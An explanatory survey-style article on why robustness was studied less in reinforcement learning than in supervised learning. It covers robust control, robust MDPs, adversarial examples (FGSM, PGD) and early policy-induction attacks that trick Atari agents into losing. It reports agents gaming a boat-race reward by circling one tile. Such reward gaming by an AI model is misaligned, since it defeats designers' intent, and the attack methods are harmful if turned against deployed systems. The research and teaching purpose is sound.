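# Why robustness was studied less in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and how that is changing

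## What robustness means in supervised and in reinforcement learning

In machine learning, robustness is a trained system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or circumstances differ from those in training. Supervised learning trains a model on a fixed set of examples to reproduce the correct output given for each one, and most image recognition works this way. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a program that acts step by step, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Engineers have used RL to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. From about 2014, research on the failure of image classifiers on slightly altered pictures grew into a large field, while the same failures in RL agents received much less study. Any explanation of that gap depends on what counts as robustness, which differs somewhat between the two fields.

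### A sign reader and a driver

To build a program that reads road signs, developers collect photographs, pair each one with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit", and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, that the aim of supervised learning is for the system to respond correctly in situations absent from the training set. The developers can test this simply by holding back some photographs and measuring the share that the network labels correctly. The result is informative only if the held-back photographs come from the same source as the ones the program processes later, and most supervised learning theory assumes that they do.

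Now take a program that drives a car. Nobody supplies the right answer for each moment. Everything outside the program (the road, the other cars, the mechanics of its own vehicle) is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, perhaps a camera image, chooses an action such as braking or steering left, and gets back a reward, a single number. The developers might set it to be positive for progress and steeply negative for a collision. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over one run, often with later rewards counting for less:

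$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* points out that a policy that picks from a short list of actions has the structure of a classifier. It takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. This suggests that policies would share the weaknesses of classifier networks, and experiments from 2017 onward showed that they do.

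Distribution shifts and adversarial examples expose those weaknesses. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, as when the sign reader trained on summer photographs has to work in snow, or the driver trained in one city has to work in another. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the system fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes cases in which classifiers mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

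Deliberate disturbances tend to do more damage than random ones. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the errors in a simulated four-legged robot's observations, within fixed limits. These errors reduced the robot's performance more than random errors from the same range.

The supervised and reinforcement learning literatures define "robustness" differently. Vassilev and colleagues tie it to withstanding attacks and do not cover inaccuracy that arises without an attacker. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines robust RL as learning policies with the best worst-case performance across a range of adversarial environments. The "adversary" in such work is often a mathematical way to represent wind, friction or an inaccurate simulator. Counting "adversarial" papers in the two fields would therefore mix studies of attacks with studies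 of these other problems.

### Errors that change the next input

Suppose the sign reader mislabels one photograph in a thousand. A mistake doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and the expected number of errors over 300 photographs is 0.3. But if the driver steers slightly too far right, its next camera image shows the kerb from closer up, a view that may have been rare in training, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

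The standard analysis of this effect comes from imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the situations the expert visits, and then let it drive for $T$ steps. At each step it has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first slip. After the slip it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it errs at every step that remains, up to $T$ of them. With $T$ occasions for a slip, the expected number of mistakes can reach

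$$T \times \epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon.$$

A minute of driving at five decisions a second is $T = 300$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 90 mistakes, compared with 0.3 for the sign reader. On some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of $T$, so the bound is not just a result of a cautious proof.

Whether errors compound this badly depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected in the task. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run. If a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, its total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. On a wide, empty road, where a good driver can return to the lane within seconds, $u$ is small and this bound grows linearly with $T$. Beside a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the bound can grow with $T^2$.

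They also tested this in a kart-racing video game on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A simple linear controller learned to predict a human driver's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Adding more laps of expert driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and none of them contained a recovery. They then let the learned controller drive, had the expert give the correct steering for the situations it got into, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. Plain copying failed in the same way in a Super Mario experiment, where Mario got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them and had never shown how to get unstuck. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) treats this problem as a central difference from ordinary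 supervised learning. In practice, a policy for recovering from mistakes has to be learned as well.

The $T^2\epsilon$ result does not carry over directly to RL, because an RL agent typically gathers its own experience. It visits its own mistakes during training and has some chance to learn to recover from them, as the kart did in the later rounds. Errors can compound again after training if a disturbance the agent never met pushes it into situations its training did not cover, where its own actions can take it even further from familiar ones. This is a reason to expect small disturbances to matter more for agents than for classifiers, but it is not a guarantee, because feedback can also help. A driver that corrects its course at every step may recover from a single bad observation that would simply be an error for a classifier.

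### Four places to disturb an agent

After training, the sign reader's only input from the outside world is the photograph. The driver repeatedly observes the road and acts on what it observes, so disturbances can enter at several points. Gu and colleagues, who built a benchmark (a shared set of tests) of more than sixty tasks, represent these disturbances as functions inserted between the agent and its environment. Most of the driving examples below follow *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that illustrates its points with an autonomous car.

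| Point of disturbance | What changes | For the driver | For the sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy receives $\tilde{s} = D_s(s)$ in place of the true state $s$ | Noise or tampering in the camera or the laser range sensor | An altered photograph |
| Action | The environment executes $\tilde{a} = D_a(a)$ in place of the chosen action $a$ | A faulty or hijacked actuator brakes less than the policy chose | No counterpart |
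| Reward | The learner receives $\tilde{r} = D_r(r)$ in place of the true reward $r$ | Someone corrupts the reward signal during training | Nearest match: wrong labels in the training set |
| Environment dynamics | The rules that turn a state and an action into the next state differ from those of training | Ice, a new city, other drivers with unfamiliar habits | No counterpart; a changed world reaches it only as different photographs |

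A corrupted reward does harm only during training, because a finished policy chooses actions from observations and doesn't use the reward. The other three disturbances in the table can occur during training, during use or both. On a simulated running robot, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observed state or the action of agents trained by standard RL algorithms. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only after training.

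Papers do not all list the same four channels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by state, action, reward and model, where "model" includes the learned network. Under any of these schemes, a threat model, which states what an attacker may know and change, must specify more for an agent than for a classifier. The sign reader's threat model mostly specifies how much the pixels may change, while the driver's must also specify the channel and the steps at which the attacker may act.

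Of the four points, researchers have studied observations the most, taking up a question that research on classifiers had already posed. Xu and colleagues observe that concerns about observations come from earlier machine learning studies, whereas concerns about the interaction, such as disturbed actions, are peculiar to RL and "have been less explored". Most work on attacking observations also took its limits on the attacker from the study of altered images.

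### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent can also behave badly in familiar surroundings because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, uses two functions to distinguish this specification problem from a robustness problem. The reward function gives the agent its reward, while the performance function, which is hidden from the agent, scores what the designers actually want. The problem is one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they are identical and the agent still does badly.

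The boat race environment from Leike and colleagues shows a specification problem. The designers want the agent to circle a track clockwise, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. Stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile earns as much reward as racing does. Both of the RL agents they trained, Rainbow and A2C, learned to do this and received good reward without circling the track as intended.

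The lava world, in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal, shows a robustness problem. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, so a direct route on such a small grid scores well above zero. Two agents, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps on one layout and were then tested with the bridge shifted by one cell. Their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some runs went straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The agents failed because their policies had fitted the training layout, not because of a flaw in the reward.

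Leike and colleagues took this distinction to suggest that safety research should put specification first. A more robust agent would collect more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but it has no such incentive to repair a faulty reward. I think this argument is weaker for agents that stop learning before deployment, because the incentive acts only through rewards collected in training. The lava agents never met the shifted bridge in training, so their training did not favour a policy that could cope with it.

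The line between robustness and specification problems is also less clear than the definition suggests. If someone corrupts the reward signal during training, the received reward no longer matches the intended one. This is a specification problem under the gridworld definition, yet Gu and colleagues list disturbed rewards among the things a robust agent should withstand. A gridworld where the agent can put a bucket over its head so that every tomato plant looks watered is also hard to classify. The agent has disturbed its own observation, which resembles a robustness problem, but the case falls under specification because the reward depends on what the agent observes.

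### Three things "lag" can mean

The claim that RL lags behind supervised learning in robustness can mean that researchers have written fewer papers about robustness in RL, that they test for it less well, or that RL systems are less robust. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Wu and colleagues call research on the security of RL "comparatively limited" and find that existing reviews deal mostly with supervised learning, but they do not count the papers. They also say they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks on deep RL and of training against them. This is hard to accept, because Xu and colleagues had surveyed both three years before and pointed to three still earlier reviews.

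There is better evidence that robustness was tested less well in RL. Zouitine and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that robust RL had long received attention but lacked a standard set of benchmarks, and they proposed one. Eight months later, Gu and colleagues proposed another, complaining that researchers often evaluated robust policies in one-off environments that were sometimes overfitted to the method under test. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) introduced a third. It contrasts the shared tools of supervised learning (RobustBench, Foolbox, CleverHans) with RL, which it says still has no widely adopted equivalent. People who build a benchmark have a motive to describe a gap, which is a reason to discount their claims a little. But the 2026 paper cites neither of the earlier two, which is a fair sign that the field is fragmented.

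Whether the systems themselves are less robust is the hardest of the three to establish, and the results of Mohan and colleagues show why. They attacked the observations of six agents and scored each by the return it kept across a range of attack sizes, where 1.0 means undisturbed performance. A simulated spacecraft lander fell to 0.59 under one attack, while the undefended driving agents on a simulated highway stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. The high driving scores may not show robustness, because one of those drivers scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that cut another highway driver to below 0.35. A policy that took the same action whatever it observed would score the same. The results for the defences are also hard to interpret. Averaging the last three observations raised the lander's score from 0.59 to 0.75 but roughly halved the score of a highway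 driver that the attacks had barely affected, although the paper's abstract credits the method with consistently strong performance.

Comparing such scores with those of classifiers is even harder. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack, means the same thing for any two classifiers tested on the same images with the same attack. Return has no common scale because its size depends on how the designer defined the reward, so a 40% loss could mean a slower landing or a crash.

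## Worst-case planning before deep learning, to 2013

Robustness research in RL lagged even though a theory of robustness for agents already existed. When researchers first described adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, control engineers had been designing against worst-case errors for about thirty years, and operations researchers had published exact methods for planning when the rules of the environment are only partly known. RL shares its mathematics with both fields, so sequential decision-making had a head start on image classification, at least in theory. That head start helped little once policies became deep networks, which needs explaining.

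### Robust control

Control engineers design rules that steer physical systems such as aircraft and motors, usually from a mathematical model of the system. Optimal control gave them a method for finding the rule that minimizes a chosen penalty. When the controller could observe the system's full state, the standard method for linear systems guaranteed a safety margin, so the system stayed stable even if its response was about half as strong as the model predicted. In practice a controller often has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control extends the method to that case. In 1978 Doyle showed by counterexample, in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, that LQG control has no guaranteed margin. However small the modelling error, there was some problem whose optimal controller would fail under it.

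Robust control grew up largely in reaction to such shortcomings. By the time of Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, its once controversial ideas had become mainstream. One branch, H-infinity control, treats everything the model gets wrong as a disturbance $w$ pushing on the system. If $z$ is the resulting error, the engineer looks for a controller that guarantees

$$\lVert z \rVert \le \eta \, \lVert w \rVert \quad \text{for every disturbance } w,$$

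where the double bars measure the total size of a signal over time and $\eta$ is a number the engineer wants to keep small. Suppose $\eta = 2$. A modelling error feeds $z$ back into the system as a new disturbance. If it does so at less than half strength, the signal shrinks on every trip round the loop and the system remains stable. The guarantee covers any modelling error below that strength, whatever its form.

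Since the guarantee has to hold for every disturbance, the design problem is a game. The controller minimises the error while an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance that maximises it. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper from 2000 with a journal version in 2005, brought this game into RL. They added a term to the reward:

$$q = r(x, u) + \eta^2 w^2.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the agent's control and $w$ is the push of a second learner, the "disturber". The agent learns to maximise the total of $q$ and the disturber learns to minimise it. The added term limits how hard the disturber pushes, because it raises the total as the push grows.

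They trained a controller in simulation to swing a 1 kg pendulum upright and hold it there, with a friction coefficient of 0.01. They then tripled the weight and raised the friction thirtyfold. The robust controller still got the pendulum up, while a standard RL controller failed. On the original pendulum, though, the standard controller had needed fewer swings. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one changed setting and a system whose state is just an angle and a speed. But the experiment is recognisably a test of robustness, because it changed the conditions between training and test, included an undefended baseline and showed that the defence worsened performance under the original conditions. Morimoto and Atkeson's *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* soon applied a similar worst-case criterion to a simulated five-link walking robot, and the resulting controller needed lower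 joint torques than a hand-tuned one.

### Planning against a set of possible worlds

Operations researchers came to the problem from statistics. Their standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. These probabilities usually have to be estimated from data, and small errors in the estimates can sharply change the best policy. J. K. Satia and R. E. Lave addressed this in 1973 by confining the probabilities to a polytope, a flat-sided region such as one defined by upper and lower limits. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), polytopes required heavy computation and led to excessively conservative policies, because they can represent statistical uncertainty very badly.

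Two papers from 2005 put the subject on its modern footing: Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both build on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

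$V(s)$ is the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, so the sum is the average value of the next state. To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the guess with the results and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

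The robust version replaces the single estimate $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$, which contains every probability distribution over next states that the designer considers possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

For each action, the inner minimum uses the distribution $p$ that is worst for the agent, and the agent chooses the action whose worst case is best. Repeated sweeps also converge here.

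Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 8. The ordinary equation values the risky action at 9, so the agent takes it. If the probability could be as low as 0.7, the robust equation values the risky action at 7, so the agent takes the safe one. The agent switches to the safe action when the lowest possible probability falls below 0.8. If the true probability is 0.9, the safe action earns 1 less on average.

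The uncertainty set can be built from data. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter account of their method, includes every distribution within a certain distance of the observed frequencies. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the report behind the 2005 article, gives a formula for the distance that yields a chosen level of confidence. The agent becomes less cautious as data accumulates. If the risky action had paid out in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% set would extend down to a payout probability of about 0.75, and the agent would play safe. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the set would extend down only to about 0.84, and the agent would take the risk.

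Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that with such sets the inner minimum reduces to a search over a single number, and concluded that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's timings, which he called preliminary, the robust calculation took almost twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states, and almost five times as long with 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136).

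Iyengar also tested the policies on randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or take a penalty and continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. He suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain why protecting against the worst case reduced earnings so little when the estimates were right.

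### Rectangularity

The robust equation takes the worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if, within the uncertainty set, the distribution that applies in one state does not limit the distributions that can apply elsewhere. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, a term he borrowed from economics. He complained that Nilim and El Ghaoui's first report had used the equation without recognising this condition.

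Rectangularity often fails to hold. Suppose a delivery drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. The wind cannot be a headwind both ways, but a rectangular set allows a headwind on each leg because the outward and return legs are different states. Iyengar's counterexample is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first says whether it is green and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third whatever the proportion. Under rectangularity, the worst case can combine 60 green balls at the first announcement, so that "not green" has probability 1/3, with 60 blue balls at the second, so that red then has probability 1/3 again. This puts the chance of red at 1/9, which is impossible for any urn with 30 red balls out of 90.

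Without rectangularity the problem becomes much harder. If the same unknown wind applies in every state, the most harmful wind depends on how much time the drone spends in each state, which in turn depends on both the policy and the wind, so a program can no longer work through the states one by one. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. The best policy may also need to randomise and to remember the past. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proved that if the policy may neither randomise nor use its history, finding the best one is NP-hard even with just two candidate sets of transition probabilities.

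A middle ground called "s-rectangularity" keeps the worst case independent across states but links the actions within a state. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, and the adversary may take a total of 0.2 off the two probabilities. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary takes the full 0.2 from that action and the agent expects 7. If the agent tosses a coin, it expects 8 however the adversary splits the 0.2. With a separate allowance of 0.2 for each action, tossing a coin would not help. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) that this looser condition typically gives better policies. They also cite a 2024 proof that these two forms of rectangularity are essentially the only ones that allow state-by-state planning for arbitrary rewards.

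Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose again each time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar thought this reasonable for road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but less so for data networks, where a packet returns almost at once. If the agent follows one fixed rule, letting the adversary choose again makes no difference over a long run with discounted rewards, because the adversary's best reply is to make the same choice every time. However, if the world is fixed but unknown, an agent with a memory could do better by working out which world it is in.

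### Why the theory stopped short of deep networks

All of these methods keep a table with one entry per state, and Iyengar's largest had 2,000 entries. The number of possible 84-by-84-pixel greyscale camera images with 256 shades has about 17,000 digits, which is too many for a table. RL handles such inputs by replacing the table with a neural network that estimates values or chooses actions directly. Iyengar considered only problems that ordinary planning could already solve exactly. He acknowledged that most interesting applications were not of this kind, and left robust approximate planning as an open problem.

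The designer also has to supply the uncertainty set. For the stopping problem with 100 states, Iyengar estimated the probabilities from a million simulated steps. Many deep RL methods never estimate transition probabilities, so they provide no central estimate to build a set around. It is also unclear which distributions over the next camera image a designer should count as possible. Research on classifiers usually sets a limit on pixel changes, which is far easier to specify.

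Worst-case planning becomes too cautious over long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9 that might be as low as 0.7. The chance of completing the task is 35% under the estimates and 3% under the rectangular worst case. An agent planning for that worst case would take a guaranteed payment of 5 rather than attempt the task for 100. If the ten estimates come from separate data, the true probabilities are very unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges, but the robust equation uses the lowest value for every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, a later paper, addresses this by tying the probabilities in different states to a small number of shared factors, much as one wind would affect every leg of the drone's flight.

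Besides these obstacles, the theory mostly addressed a different weakness from the one researchers found in deep networks. In a robust MDP, the agent always knows its true state, and the uncertainty is about what happens next. An adversarial example changes what the agent sees without changing the world. A planner from 2005 could account for ice that made a car skid, but not for a sticker that made the car misread a stop sign. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares its title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, found that most research on robust RL concerned uncertain transitions.

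Morimoto and Doya's disturber was easier to extend to deep reinforcement learning because it needs neither a table nor an explicit list of distributions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* revived the idea for deep policies in 2017.

### What robustness costs in computation and data

Work on the theory continued after 2013, with applications in hospital management, medical decisions and energy systems. Computing time is now a smaller obstacle, because the algorithms of Ho and colleagues solve many s-rectangular problems in only a logarithmic factor more time than ordinary MDPs take. These algorithms also run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers.

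The results on data are more surprising. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, review how many simulated transitions an agent needs in order to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the requirements are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\underbrace{\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}}_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\, \sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2}}_{\text{robust}}.$$

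The robust formula applies to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, where $\sigma$ is the largest amount of probability the adversary can move from some outcomes to others. Lowering the risky action's chance from 0.9 to 0.7 corresponds to $\sigma = 0.2$. With that value and $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary problem needs about $1{,}000{,}000 \times SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples and the robust one needs about $50{,}000 \times SA/\varepsilon^2$, a twentieth as many. A matching lower bound shows that no method can solve the robust problem with substantially fewer samples.

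Part of this saving comes from the pessimism itself, which leaves less to learn because the agent's actions matter less. At every step the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so good states lose most of their advantage. The robust equation implies that the values of any two states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, which is about 4.8 here, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem.

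The saving also depends on how the designer measures distance. Chi and colleagues report that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning for some set sizes under the chi-square divergence, which penalises squared changes relative to the original probabilities. Rare events are a likely reason. A chi-square set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 outcome to about one in 300, but not make an impossible outcome possible. The agent therefore has to find out which rare disasters can happen. Under total variation, the adversary can make any outcome possible, so the agent doesn't need to learn this from data.

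Both formulas assume that the agent can query a simulator from any state any number of times, and both grow in proportion to the number of states. If an agent treats each possible camera image as a separate state, no dataset could be large enough, whether or not the policy has to be robust.

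## Adversarial examples and the first attacks on learned policies, 2013–2018

In December 2013, researchers at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. That month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers could fail on altered pictures that looked unchanged to a person. Both the attack and a deep RL agent to try it on therefore existed by the end of 2013, but the first attacks on such agents appeared only in January 2017. By then, work on classifiers had already gone through several rounds of attack and defence.

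### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, with each of its $m$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation program to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the label $l$. The loss, which is the error score that training reduces, is low when the network gives $l$ a high probability.

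They found such a change for every image they tried, on networks ranging from small digit readers to AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier. After the change, AlexNet labelled a school bus and a white dog as ostriches. The average distortion in a sample of 64 photos was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" around ordinary images and that random sampling almost never finds them.

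The examples also carried over from one network to another. Digits altered to defeat a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20% error rate in a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, though the rate was under 7% in the other direction. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some examples carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they were not accidents of a single training run. This property, called transferability, later let attackers build examples on a substitute network without access to the target.

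### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are too linear, and that this is enough to make them vulnerable to adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a classifier that reads four pixels $x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4)$ with weights $w = (0.4, -0.6, 0.5, -0.5)$. Its score is

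$$z = 0.36 - 0.12 + 0.35 - 0.20 = 0.39,$$

and it gives the label "stop" a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, about 60%. If "stop" is correct, the loss is $J = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. Its gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = -(1 - \sigma(z))\, w_i, \quad \text{or} \quad (-0.16,\ 0.24,\ -0.20,\ 0.20).$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each pixel adds to the score separately, so the best attack moves every pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, which depends only on the sign of the gradient. The altered image is $(0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5)$, its score is 0.19, and the probability of "stop" drops to 55%. The predicted label is still "stop" because the attack lowers the score by only $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

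Suppose the classifier now takes 784 pixels, as in a 28-by-28 image of a digit, its weights all have size 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is cut to 0.01. The score falls by $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 784 = 3.92$. A score of 2, or 88% confidence in the right answer, becomes −1.92, or 13%. In general the shift is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels and an average weight size of $m$, so it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny. If the signs of the pixel changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by only $0.01 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$.

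Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same rule to deep networks and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the change to the image, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. For a deep network this is an approximation. They expected it to work because designers favour components that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. It is also very cheap, since the usual training software can compute the gradient in a single backward pass.

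The test results fitted their explanation. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% normally and 99% under an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. On a photograph, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

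Because these attacks took little computation, they also made a defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, in which they trained a larger digit network with equal weight on ordinary and attacked images and recomputed the attacks as the network changed. This cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left that error above 86%. Error on ordinary digits also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78%, so in this case robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy. However, when the network misread an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81%.

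### Training against the worst case

A network trained against one-step attacks may still fail against stronger ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by defining what a robust classifier should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

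$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as up to $\epsilon$ per pixel. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss $L$. The outer minimum is training, which searches for the weights with the lowest average loss under that attack. The robust Bellman equation of 2005 had the same structure, a worst case inside and a best response outside. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their version involves only the next label, so it needs neither a table of states nor a model of what happens afterwards.

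To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves the image back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. To check whether this search could get stuck at a weak attack, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Some of the harmful changes they found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which the purely linear account does not predict.

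Mądry and colleagues' best network for digits kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their best for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, kept 46%. Under attacks built on a substitute network, accuracy was above 95% on digits and 64% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", which was optimistic given that the photograph classifier got more than half of the attacked images wrong. The guarantee also depends on solving the inner problem exactly, and PGD can find harmful changes but cannot prove that none exist. They published their code and publicly challenged others to break the two networks.

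### The first attacks on agents

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, reasoned that a DQN should be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as classifiers are, because the two are trained so similarly. They tested a DQN that learned Pong from stacks of four 80-by-80 greyscale frames. One method from classifier research, applied to 100 stored observations at a time, changed the network's chosen action in every case. More than 70% of the altered observations also affected a second DQN.

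They then attacked an agent during training. The attacker first trained a DQN on the negative of the game score, so that it learned to lose. The attacker also trained a replica of the target on the target's observations. At each step, the attacker looked up the losing DQN's action, used the replica to compute a pixel change that made this action look best, and passed the altered frame to the target. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Because the attack never stopped, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the agent learning a bad policy and how much from the altered frames misleading it at each step.

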